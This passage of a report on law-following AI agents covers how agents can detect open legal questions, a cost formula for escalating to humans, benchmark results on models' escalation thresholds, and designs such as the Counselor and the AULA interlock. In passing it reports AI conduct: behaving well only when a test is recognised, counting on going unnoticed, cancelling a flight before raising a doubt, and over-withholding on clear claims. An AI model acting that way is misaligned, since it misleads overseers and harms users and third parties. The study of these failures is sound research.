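| Conflicting precedents | Splits between courts, and reasons that no court has weighed | Disputes that never produced a ruling |

**Stated confidence** is the easiest signal to obtain, but it is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. When the right holding was missing, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91. Rejecting answers below 90 removed many of the mistakes, so the ratings contained some information. But finding a good cut-off requires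 examples with known answers, which open questions lack, so lawyers would have to label examples as open or settled instead. A model could also be rightly confident about how a court will rule on a question that no court has yet decided.

**Disagreement among models** worked better in Demir's test. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same one, the figure fell to 9.4%, with little extra computing. The share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

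Checking whether several models agree works only if they make different mistakes. When all four of Rhodes's models called a regulatory condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time, though they agreed on only a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where they tended to make the same mistake, they were right only 83% of the time. A panel of many copies of one model would be even weaker.

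Rhodes therefore wrote the check that each condition implied and tested that check. Each check could read only records that the agent could not change, so an agent could not prove consent by ticking its own consent box. This method rejected five of the seven conditions that the panel had wrongly approved. But it also cut the share of conditions that the system could handle without a model's judgment from 56% to 27%, and the conditions it accepted were right only 85% of the time.

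**Rewording** the question shows whether the model is responding to its substance. When Rhodes put neutral wording around the conditions, Opus changed its label on 33% of the contested ones and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. However, Sonnet's two rates were close, and Llama changed its label more often on the clear conditions, so an operator would have to test this signal on its own model first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe using the signal in content moderation, where a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ.

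Asking a model the same question repeatedly in the same words is less informative. In a small test by Rhodes with 20 conditions, the consistency of a model's answers over five attempts was no better than chance at separating conditions that can be checked from those that require judgment. The model often made the same questionable judgment every time.

**Arguing both sides** is closer to what lawyers do. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had split. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups, using some of the same models and some others, acted as judge. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won 58%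 to 71% of the time, and about 60% to 63% when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge.

An agent could have a model argue each side several times and escalate if the verdict changes. But every case in the experiment was hard, so it is unclear how often a skilled advocate would also change a model's verdict on a settled question. Suttle and Lillis point out that a steady verdict may mean that the model has a firm view of the law, or that it cannot compare the arguments and is favouring whichever came first. Even so, the exercise produces the best argument against the agent's preferred reading, which is useful to whoever decides.

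**Conflicting precedents** are different because the evidence lies outside the model, where a lawyer can check it. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose translating legal rules into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for law. A Catala program reports a conflict if two exceptions to a rule both apply, and a gap if no rule covers the facts.

One approach to case law draws on the philosopher John Horty's idea that each decision ranks some reasons above others. Suppose a court has held that a park's vehicle ban covers mopeds because the danger from their speed outweighs their recreational use. An equally dangerous motorised scooter must then count as a vehicle. An ambulance's emergency function is a reason the court has never weighed, so a later court may decide either way. An agent can therefore look for a relevant reason that no earlier case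 has ranked.

Someone still has to identify the reasons and translate the law, and either step can hide a disputed reading. A program with no internal conflicts may have adopted one side's interpretation. A lack of conflict between published cases can also mislead. Steging and Zbiegień note that a settlement leaves the court's likely decision unknown, and that a judgment nobody appealed may not reflect how a higher court would have ruled.

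Where courts have interpreted the law, conflicting precedents seem to be the best first signal, because the agent can show them to a human. Disagreement between models from different makers, each asked the question in several wordings, is a reasonable second check, especially where there are few cases. A model's stated confidence is too weak a signal to use alone. These studies did not combine the signals, so an operator would need to test the combination on questions its own lawyers had already classified as open or settled.

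### Don't lawyers disagree too?

Lawyers also disagree about which questions are open, so low agreement among models might reflect the law rather than a defect in the models.

Rhodes replies that models facing real ambiguity would hedge. Instead, the models gave confident and opposite labels, each leaned in its own direction, and some changed their labels when only the wording changed. The lack of hedging is weak evidence, because the instructions forbade hedging. The label changes after rewording are better evidence, although they varied a good deal between models.

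The experiments also don't show how well several lawyers would agree on the same conditions, which would be the most useful comparison. Rhodes had only one human annotator. Experts in other fields can score as low as the models did. Rhodes cites trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 in which clinicians using explicit criteria reached a kappa of only 0.20 to 0.39 on six diagnoses and less than 0.20 on three others. The models may therefore have done no worse than lawyers would have.

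Even then, an operator would have more reason to worry about an agent than about one eccentric lawyer, because every copy of the agent would act on the same view.

If one careful lawyer can defend a second answer to a legal question, that is also good evidence that the question is open, even if a colleague is sure it is closed. An operator does not need a precise boundary between open and closed questions that everyone accepts, as long as the doubtful cases reach someone who can examine them, in numbers that person can handle.

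Lawyers can identify some open questions before the agent is running. For a shopping agent, they could read the few statutes that matter most and mark the terms that courts have not settled, such as "accessed". The agent would then escalate whenever its plan depended on a marked term, regardless of its own confidence. But the list would need updating as courts decide cases, and it could never be complete. Federal regulations alone contain more than a million binding restrictions, according to a count Rhodes cites, and an agent may encounter one that nobody has marked.

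## Deciding when a question is worth a human's time

An agent that has noticed a legal doubt still has to decide whether to interrupt someone about it. Asking takes a person's time and delays the task, while acting without asking risks breaking the law. If the operator can express both in money, a short calculation settles the choice, but the figures are hard to get.

### The basic rule

Call the cost of asking c, the cost of a wrong act w, and the probability that the agent is right p. Assume for now that a correct act costs nothing and that the human always answers correctly. Acting then costs (1 − p)w on average and asking costs c, so the agent should ask when

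c < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c/w.

An agent should ask a human when its probability of being right is below the escalation threshold, 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of asking and w is the cost of a wrong act. If a quick answer from a lawyer costs $10 and a wrong act costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. An agent that is 60% sure would lose $16 on average by acting, which is more than the $10 cost of asking, so it should ask. At 90% it would lose only $4 on average, so it should act.

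DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimates are calibrated. They also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the agent overrates itself by 15 percentage points, it reports 75% when its true chance of being right is 60%, so it acts on questions where that chance is between 60% and 75% instead of escalating them. If it underrates itself by the same amount, it keeps escalating until its true chance of being right reaches 90%, and pays $10 to avoid an expected loss of as little as $4.

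A bias in an agent's confidence costs more when errors are more expensive. If questions are spread evenly over all probabilities, a bias of μ adds wμ²/2 to the average cost of a question, where w is the cost of an error. With a $40 error, a 15-point bias adds 45 cents. With a $1,000 error, the threshold for acting without asking is 99%, and an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 15 points loses an extra $11.25 per question, so it would do better to ask every time for $10.

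### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on decisions drawn from records of human behaviour. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The models received a hint about how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. Each model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human.

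The study compared cases with different hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

| Family | Model that escalates less | Model that escalates more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, 53% | GPT-5-nano, 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 56% | 397B, 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, over 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick, 92% | 3.3 70B, over 100% |

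A threshold over 100% comes from extending a straight line fitted to the model's choices, and means the model would escalate most cases even if the hint indicated perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so if an operator switches to a cheaper model from the same company, its lawyers could suddenly get far more questions, or almost none. Other tests found even lower thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B kept answering questions until its confidence fell to about 39%.

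The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also often wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred these estimates from how often each model escalated. They found overconfidence in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case (66%). Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator that checks calibration only on average could miss an agent that escalates too many contract questions and too few privacy questions.

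### Can a model learn the rule?

The study then told two models that a wrong act is four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often they made the better choice. At that ratio, a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

| What the model got | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The hint and the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
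| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on step-by-step answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

But that model had learned to do the sum without learning to estimate the probability. Without the hint, which legal questions do not come with, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the fourfold cost ratio.

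Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models largely failed to act on their own confidence estimates. Ten models could answer or skip exam questions, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should skip any question on which it is less than 99% sure. The models hardly skipped more as the penalty rose, even when explicitly told to use their own confidence. When the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, results improved for all ten on the hardest exam. GPT-5-mini's average loss under heavy penalties fell by more than four fifths. The model should therefore supply only the confidence estimate, and ordinary software should compare it with the threshold.

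### Newer models and a legal test

None of these tasks involved legal work, and most of the models now have successors. Later tests suggest that the differences between models persist. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short office tasks such as deleting files and moving meetings. Some pairs of tasks differed only in how serious a mistake would be. In these pairs, higher stakes cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting by 100 percentage points but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 12. There were too few pairs for the exact figures to mean much, but the two models clearly responded differently to the stakes.

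Every model in Pochampally's study also stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but 4.2% of its own attempts. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. An operator should still measure the threshold while the agent is working, because a questionnaire may make the agent look more careful than it is.

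*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one safe to complete and one with a flaw that should have stopped the agent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On the flawed tasks, models held back about as often when they were only writing a report (62%) as when they were about to change something in the world (63%), so the higher w in the second case seems to have made no difference.

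*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on unemployment claims from Colorado, giving them the statutes and the state's own guidance for its adjudicators. When a claim lacked a fact that the law required, the systems recognised this only 15% of the time on average. Stronger warnings made them withhold decisions on clear claims too. A procedure that made the system list every legal requirement and check which ones the facts supported reached 89% accuracy overall. The test covered missing facts, not unsettled law, but an agent has to spot both before it can judge whether a question is worth a human's time.

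### Ten thousand copies with one question

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider one agent with one decision. The extension to many copies is not in their paper, but it takes only one more step. Suppose N copies of an agent face the same question on the same facts, and one answer would serve them all. If their shared reading is wrong, the total cost is Nw. Acting therefore costs (1 − p)Nw on average, while asking once still costs c. The operator should ask once when

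p < 1 − c/(Nw).

Take a question that needs a $43,700 ruling, the standard IRS fee, and a mistake that costs $50.

| Copies facing the question | Total cost if all are wrong | Ask if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | Never ask |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | $5 million | 99% |

Seeking a ruling is never worthwhile for a single case, because a mistake would cost only $50 even if it were certain to happen. The break-even point is 874 cases, and at 10,000 cases the operator should seek a ruling unless it is more than about 91% sure of its answer.

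No single copy can work this out, because each one sees a $50 problem and has no reason to spend thousands on it. The operator has to keep a shared record of the questions its agents meet and add up the stakes. N should include only the cases that the answer can still affect. If half of the 10,000 purchases go ahead before the ruling arrives, 5,000 remain and the threshold drops to about 83%. It is therefore better to ask early, when a product launches and almost all of its cases are still to come.

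This calculation applies to an IRS ruling only if the operator's own tax is at stake in every case. If 10,000 customers each needed a ruling, even the reduced fee for substantially identical requests, which the accounting firm RSM lists as $4,370 each, would be more than 87 times the cost of the mistake. A lawyer's opinion is easier to share but isn't binding.

The copies' facts must also really match. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can eventually perform nearly as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often. Their proof assumes that the agent can apply an answer to similar situations, though less reliably as the situations differ more. In law, a small difference can matter a great deal. Two purchases may look identical to software even though one shop has sent a letter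 forbidding such purchases.

### What is the probability a probability of?

It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to be 80% sure of its answer to an open legal question. A prediction about whether a hotel guest will cancel can eventually be checked, but an open legal question may never get an authoritative answer.

An agent's 80% confidence that an act is legal could mean an 80% chance that a court would uphold it. Lawfare describes this kind of prediction as a crucial task for law-following agents. The forecast has to assume that the case reaches the court. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of losing, and the loss from acting wrongly (w) is four times the loss from asking a human (c). The expected loss from acting is 1.2c, so the agent should ask. But if only one such act in ten leads to a lawsuit, and the agent counts that in its favour, the expected loss falls to 0.12c and it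 goes ahead. It would then be like a taxpayer who files without asking because the IRS audits so few returns. O'Keefe and colleagues already bar an agent from counting on a bribe or a pardon, and it seems reasonable to bar it from counting on going unnoticed too.

The 80% could instead be the chance that the operator's own lawyer would approve. That is close to what DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured, since their "right" answers were choices that people had made. It is also much more practical, because each escalation produces an answer within days and the operator can use those answers to check the agent's calibration. Courts rule too rarely for that. But lawyers can approve things that are illegal, and if the legal team is lax, an agent that predicts its approvals perfectly will hardly ever ask.

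A forecast of how a court would rule is the better number to put in the formula, and the lawyers' answers are a useful check on it. The operator should record which one it uses, because an agent that is 80% sure what a judge would decide will ask about different things than one that is 80% sure what its boss would say.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested dilemmas with no right answer, about whom a driverless car should save. Six models escalated 68% to 100% of these, with or without a hint. This is mildly encouraging, but a choice between killing pedestrians and killing passengers is obviously contested, and a dispute over the meaning of "accessed" is harder to spot.

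### When asking would not help

The basic rule assumes that the human is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of one AI system handing work to a stronger one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q)w, and the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask becomes q − c/w. With w = 4c, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% if the lawyer is right 90% of the time, and to 45% if the lawyer is right 70% of the time.

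On an open legal question, a lawyer may predict the court's ruling no better than the agent does, and in that case asking is never worthwhile under the formula. Asking can still make sense in practice, because a person with authority can also change the plan or accept the risk on behalf of the company that will bear it.

Whether a human can help is a separate question from how likely the agent is to be wrong. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested this by replaying an agent's attempts at simulated household tasks and trying each option from the same point. Among the attempts most likely to fail, handing over to an expert was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. Better calibration could not separate the two groups because their probabilities of failure overlapped. On 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of handovers used them less often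 than one triggered by the risk of failure (35% against 48%), and more of its tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). An operator can collect similar evidence by recording which escalations changed what the agent did. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when reviewers are short of time, they should take the cases where review would most reduce expected losses, after allowing for their own mistakes.

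An agent can also drop a plan that may be unlawful. If losing a kettle purchase costs the user $2 and asking costs $10, an agent that minimises cost will abandon doubtful purchases without asking. Users are unlikely to complain about a $2 loss, but across 10,000 users the losses total $20,000, which might have paid for a legal opinion that all the purchases were lawful. Operators should log the plans that agents drop as well as the ones they escalate.

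### Delay

Delay is often the larger part of the cost of asking a human. Suppose a wrong filing costs $400 and a lawyer's answer costs $50. If the answer is immediate, asking is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than 87.5% confident that its filing is right. If the answer takes five days and each day of delay costs $20, asking costs $150 and the threshold falls to 62.5%. The agent will then guess on many questions it would otherwise have asked about, so a faster legal team can make the agent more careful.

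An agent that has time can look for more evidence before it asks. Shaikh shows that this option has value because new evidence may change the agent's decision, even though the agent cannot expect the evidence to make it more confident on average. Searching further makes sense when an answer exists but is hard to find, since one more case might settle the matter for a few cents. When the question is truly open, more reading mostly adds delay.

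### Harms the formula handles badly

A low average loss is not enough when some mistakes cannot be undone. An agent that is 99.9% safe each time it acts has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 acts without a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent facing irreparable mistakes will almost certainly cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking its mentor for help. The exception is when the agent can learn how the mentor decides from a limited number of answers, and legal decisions may not be regular enough for that.

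The formula accounts for high stakes, since the threshold rises with w, but it is least reliable where a mistake would do the most damage. If a wrong act is a thousand times worse than asking, the threshold is 99.9%, and there is little reason to trust that any model's estimate of its own confidence is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

The agent must also ask before it takes a step it cannot undo. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A legal agent could make the same mistake by filing a document before raising a doubt about it.

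Other losses fall on third parties and don't appear in the operator's accounts. If an agent wrongly files an eviction claim, the landlord's software company may refund a $50 fee while a tenant loses a home. Setting w at $50 would match the company's loss, but it would be a terrible rule because it ignores the tenant's. The operator has to include harm to third parties, but it has an incentive to underestimate that harm because it doesn't pay for it.

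A more basic objection is that the formula treats breaking the law as an expense. In the $43,700 example, an agent certain that its act was illegal would still have no reason to ask, and nothing in the formula would stop it from going ahead. The law-following agent that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would refuse, however little the violation would cost. An operator can address this by using the formula only for real doubt and having the agent refuse whenever it is confident that an act is unlawful. It is harder to say how much doubt to tolerate. Participants at the Cambridge workshop noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and the workshop's report concludes that agents probably should not obey every law perfectly. An agent should not treat a 5% risk of mislabelling a parcel the same way as a 5% risk of fraud, even if the expected fines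 match.

### Fixed lists

An alternative is to list acts that always need a human, such as signing a declaration under penalty of perjury or using a website whose owner has objected.

| | Fixed list | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must supply | The risky acts, named in advance | A probability and two costs for each act |
| Typical mistakes | Sends plain cases to a human and misses acts that nobody listed | Acts on an overconfident estimate or a low figure for harm |
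| How an auditor can check it | Compare the agent's log with the list | Compare past estimates with the answers that came back |

Models are much better at following a written rule than at judging when to ask. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies, and they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. In all six errors, a model asked an unnecessary question because the case mentioned a legal hold or pending review that was irrelevant under the policy. The checklist in the unemployment study probably worked for a similar reason, since it replaced general doubt with specific things to look for.

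Lists can also look better than they are. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that asked for permission whenever one of 14 risky words appeared, and for information whenever one of 15 phrases did. It agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But across 48 pairs of tasks that differed in one important feature, such as whether a deletion was permanent, the rule's answer changed in only 9. Pochampally had designed the rule to expose this weakness. A company's list could have the same weakness by accident, if it includes "sue" and "terminate" but omits an ordinary word like "access".

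The two methods work best together. The list should cover acts that are irreversible, that could seriously hurt third parties, or that depend on a term the operator's lawyers have marked as unsettled. For everything else, software can apply the cost rule, using the model's estimate and the number of copies of the agent facing the same question. A shopping agent's list would include a letter of objection from a shop, while the cost rule could handle a doubt about whether a $30 kettle counts as a business expense.

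Changes to the list are also easier to spot. An operator tired of answering questions can reduce their number by lowering its figure for w, which few people would notice, whereas doing the same with a list requires someone to delete a line.

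## Choosing who should answer an agent's legal question

When a fixed list or a cost rule requires an agent to stop and ask, the agent needs someone to ask. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposed set of controls for AI agents, would pass doubtful cases upward, as employees do with decisions at the edge of their authority. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stops work until it gets an answer, which may come from a human, a more senior agent or an outside process. The choice matters for a legal question because only some of these can be held responsible for a mistake.

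### What makes a decision-maker accountable

A decision-maker is the human or body that answers an escalated question and has to account for the answer. It needs authority, the relevant facts and enough time, and it must face some consequence for answering badly.

Authority means the power to stop the plan, change it, or accept the risk on behalf of whoever will bear it. A support worker who can only click "approve" does not have this authority. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) note in *When Should Algorithms Resign?* that EU data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if the person involved cannot influence the outcome.

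The person asked often both lacks the relevant facts and is asked too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that approval prompts can be too frequent, too technical, or too late to affect the decision that mattered. For instance, by the time a shopping agent asks its user to confirm payment for a kettle, it has already logged in to Amazon, which was the legally doubtful step.

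Whoever answers can be held accountable for a bad answer without being punished. Nobody can sue a judge over a wrong ruling, but judges publish their reasons and a higher court can reverse the ruling, as the Ninth Circuit did with Judge Chesney's.

| Who answers | Authority | Facts | Time needed | Consequence of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Over their own money and accounts | Knows what they want, but rarely the law | Seconds, if still at the screen | May be personally liable |
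| The operator's manager | Can change the plan or accept a risk for the company | Knows the product and what it earns | Hours or days | Job and budget, unless the manager has left before anyone sues |
| The operator's lawyer | Advises, but usually cannot accept the risk | Knows the law, but needs someone to supply the facts | Days | Malpractice claims and professional discipline |
| The AI developer | Over the model, but not the operator's business | Knows how the model behaves, but not what a shop wrote to the operator | None at the moment of asking, if it trained the answer in | Lawsuits and lost customers |
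| A regulator | Over its own enforcement | Mostly what the asker reports | Weeks to a year or more | Criticism and sometimes review in court |
| A court | Over the parties | Evidence from both sides | Months to years | Reversal on appeal |

Nobody in the table does well on every point, partly because an open question involves deciding both what the law requires and whether to act before that is settled. A court can decide what the law requires, while a manager can decide whether to act, at least when the company will bear the loss. For most questions that arise inside a company, the best decision-maker is a manager who has power over the product and a lawyer's written view. The lawyer alone usually can't commit the company, and the manager alone may not understand the risk.

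It makes sense for an agent to ask a shopper whether they still want a kettle if the shop may cancel the order, but not what "accessed" means in a hacking statute. Operators may be tempted to leave legal questions to the user anyway, because a prompt such as "Amazon may object to this purchase. Continue?" takes the operator almost no effort and may shift the blame. Bhatt and Sargeant describe a 2023 case in which jurors did not blame Tesla's Autopilot for a fatal crash, because the company had told drivers to keep full control of the car. A shopper who clicks "continue" could end up in a similar position to the driver, while understanding far less than the operator's lawyers.

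### The Counselor

In 2022, three years before the longer paper on law-following AI, O'Keefe proposed that an agent unsure about the law consult a legal adviser, called the Counselor. The agent would need to recognise when it was unsure enough to ask, but would not need to know all the law. The Counselor could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expected an adviser that was at least partly automated to work best in the long run.

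The Counselor would estimate how likely the act was to be illegal and how serious the legal consequences would be, assuming a fair dispute in which everyone knew all the relevant facts and both sides had equally good lawyers. The chance that nobody would sue or that the evidence would stay hidden would therefore not lower the estimated risk. The agent would give that risk heavy weight in deciding whether to act.

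The best argument for a separate adviser, such as the Counselor, is that it has no stake in the task. An agent told to buy a kettle has a reason to conclude that the purchase is lawful.

One early critic objected that if the Counselor is itself part of the AI, the original problem remains. O'Keefe replied that it makes little difference whether the agent asks another system or works out the law itself, as long as it is motivated to find out. That reply is fair when the answer can be found. On an open question, the Counselor's main value is that it is separate from the agent, because a second copy of the same model is likely to choose the same doubtful reading. Even a separate Counselor depends on the agent for its facts, and O'Keefe acknowledged that an agent hoping for approval might leave some out.

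### Algorithmic resignation

Bhatt and Sargeant want organisations to decide in advance when an AI system must withdraw and leave a decision to a person. They call this algorithmic resignation. The trigger can be the system's uncertainty, the expertise of the person using it, or the setting. A law firm might let paralegals use a chatbot for routine tasks but bar attorneys from using it for legal advice. In milder versions, the system stays available but shows a warning or suggests a manual review.

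Unlike the Counselor, which adds a second opinion, resignation withholds the machine's own. Bhatt and Sargeant cite research in which people who relied too heavily on AI often did worse than they or the system would have done alone. A manager who reads a fluent memo concluding that a purchase is lawful may never look for the opposing argument. An agent that resigned would pass on the shop's letter, the statute and the step it planned to take, but not its conclusion. This suits open questions well, since the operator is asking because it wants someone else's judgment.

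The drawback is that the person may lose useful research. A good model might have found a decisive case that a tired manager might miss. The operator can limit this loss by having the agent hand over its sources and the best argument for each side, without a verdict.

When an agent withdraws from a task, such as an overnight purchase, there may also be nobody to take over, so the task fails. Bhatt and Sargeant's examples mostly avoid this problem. A paralegal whose chatbot withdraws, for instance, is still there to continue the work. Selective withdrawal can be unfair too. Lawfare gives the example of an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime, and so refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

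### Deciding most cases in advance

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would have a person make most of the decisions before the agent starts work. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, an operator registers each agent to an identified legal person. The responsible person sets the agent's powers in documents that combine ordinary legal text with code. A separate program, the "legal interlock", checks every legally significant act against these documents before it happens and returns one of four verdicts:

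- **Allow** or **deny**, when the documents settle the case.
- **Escalate**, when they do not settle it, or when they list that kind of act as needing human judgment.
- **Forward**, when another part of the system has to decide.

An operator's lawyers could, for example, have the interlock escalate any purchase from a shop that has sent a letter of objection.

Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which a machine will buy and sell shares. The machine makes the trades, but they can fairly be attributed to the investor. By setting terms in advance, one person can govern far more acts than by approving each one. The interlock raises escalations, so the agent cannot suppress them, and the system records each human approval with the name of the person who gave it.

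AULA can also help parties avoid an open question. Two companies can sign shared terms that both their interlocks apply. If Amazon and Perplexity had agreed on when the Assistant could shop, they would have had little reason to argue over what "accessed" means. But companies that disagree as deeply as those two are the least likely to sign.

The main weakness is that nobody can foresee everything. Blycha and colleagues adapt an example from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in which an agent runs an online business profitably by dubious means. A spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not stop that agent from misleading customers about prices. To address this, AULA has a designated evaluator compare the act with a plain-language standard, such as a rule against misleading customers. If the evaluator is an AI model, it does much the same job as an automated Counselor.

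AULA has no results yet. Blycha and colleagues are running supercomputer simulations to compare it with existing controls. They also cite tests at Flinders University in Australia of a simpler system that surrounded AI models with fixed rules for answering questions from the public sector. The system improved all four models tested, over about 12,600 responses. But two other controls, which required citations and limited the sources a model could use, produced 39% to 97% of the improvement, so it is unclear how much the escalation rules contributed. The researchers also limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded agents.

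### Predicting the court and acting

The alternative to all three is for the agent to predict what a court would decide and act on that. Only this approach needs neither an adviser nor someone to write rules for the case. A serious argument for it is that a lawyer facing an open question is also predicting, and may do no better.

When O'Keefe et al. (2025) predicted that agents could mostly do their own legal reasoning, the evidence was mixed. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the right rule only 59.2% of the time. Models have since become much better at both tasks, and lack of skill is no longer the strongest objection to relying on an agent's own legal predictions.

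A stronger objection is that people affected by a legal decision need reasons they can contest. A customer given only a forecast of "82% lawful" has no reasoning to dispute. Lawfare's report accepts that prediction is useful but adds that explanation is crucial to the legal system. It also notes that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions, so a model trained on those opinions learns from an incomplete record.

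Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a different problem, "performative compliance". Some models have behaved well when they recognised a test and differently at other times. An agent could give sound legal forecasts during evaluation but, in use, favour whichever reading of the law lets it finish the task. An adviser in a separate system would have a chance of noticing this.

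### Speed, legitimacy and automated advisers

Some of these options are too slow for small decisions. Someone buying a kettle will wait for AULA's interlock, an automated Counselor or a prediction, but not for a human lawyer. Slower decisions leave time to consult a person, and the stakes are usually high enough to justify the cost.

The more people an answer governs, the more public legitimacy it needs. An operator's lawyer doesn't need a public mandate to advise a single client, but a developer that supplied the same Counselor to every operator would in practice decide what the law meant for millions of transactions. Kolt and colleagues trace law's public legitimacy to open and accountable processes, and contrast it with the policies that AI companies write for their own models, often with little public input. O'Keefe's Counselor gains some of the law's legitimacy by trying to answer as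 a fair court would. Someone other than the company selling the Counselor should also check that it does.

The hardest disagreement is over whether an automated adviser can be accountable. It can have the facts and answer almost immediately, and an operator can give it authority by committing to follow its answers. But it is difficult to make it bear the consequences of bad advice, because software has no licence to lose and no money of its own.

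The law could partly change that. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish "entities without legal personhood" and British authorised unit trusts, a kind of investment fund. Neither is a legal person, yet each can hold separate assets and face lawsuits or penalties. An AI agent could have a similar status, with a reserve of money to pay fines and a regulator able to suspend it. An automated Counselor could be set up this way too. A reserve would help compensate people harmed by a bad answer, but it would improve later answers only if whoever lost the money also controlled how the adviser worked.

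For now, an automated adviser gives private advice, and the decision-maker is whoever chose beforehand to act on it. O'Keefe et al. take a similar view of agents, and would still hold their developers and the people who direct them responsible for making them follow the law. An operator could apply this by having a named manager sign a policy that lets agents follow the Counselor's advice on purchases under $100, unless the shop has objected.

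AULA offers a sensible rule for everything outside such a policy. Its machine-learning components may refuse an act or demand another approval, but they can never turn a refusal into permission. Software could likewise block an act that raises an open legal question or refer it to a person, but only a person could approve it. Wrongly refusing to act can also cause harm, however. Blycha and colleagues note that it could put the operator in breach of contract.

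### When the operator would rather not know

All of these arrangements depend on the operator wanting a correct answer, and it may not. Suppose an operator is considering having its agents add a paid warranty to customers' orders by default. The feature would earn $500,000 but has a 40% chance of being unlawful. If it is unlawful, customers would lose $2 million, of which the operator would expect to repay only $300,000 because few of them would sue. Assume for simplicity that a lawyer charges $10,000 and is always right.

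| | Average result for the operator | Average result for operator and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | $380,000 | −$300,000 |
| Ask, and launch only if lawful | $290,000 | $290,000 |

Asking is much better overall, but it costs the operator $90,000. The operator would prefer to ask only if it expected to repay more than $525,000 for an unlawful launch, slightly more than the feature earns. It may also not want a record of the question, like the taxpayers in Givati's study who stay silent to avoid scrutiny.

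The same incentive can distort the answer when the agent does ask. A manager who hears that the feature has a 40% chance of being unlawful can still expect the company to make money from it. Bhatt and Sargeant point out that managers and employees may also have different motives from the owners. For example, a manager with a quarterly target gets the credit for a launch and may have changed jobs before the first lawsuit.

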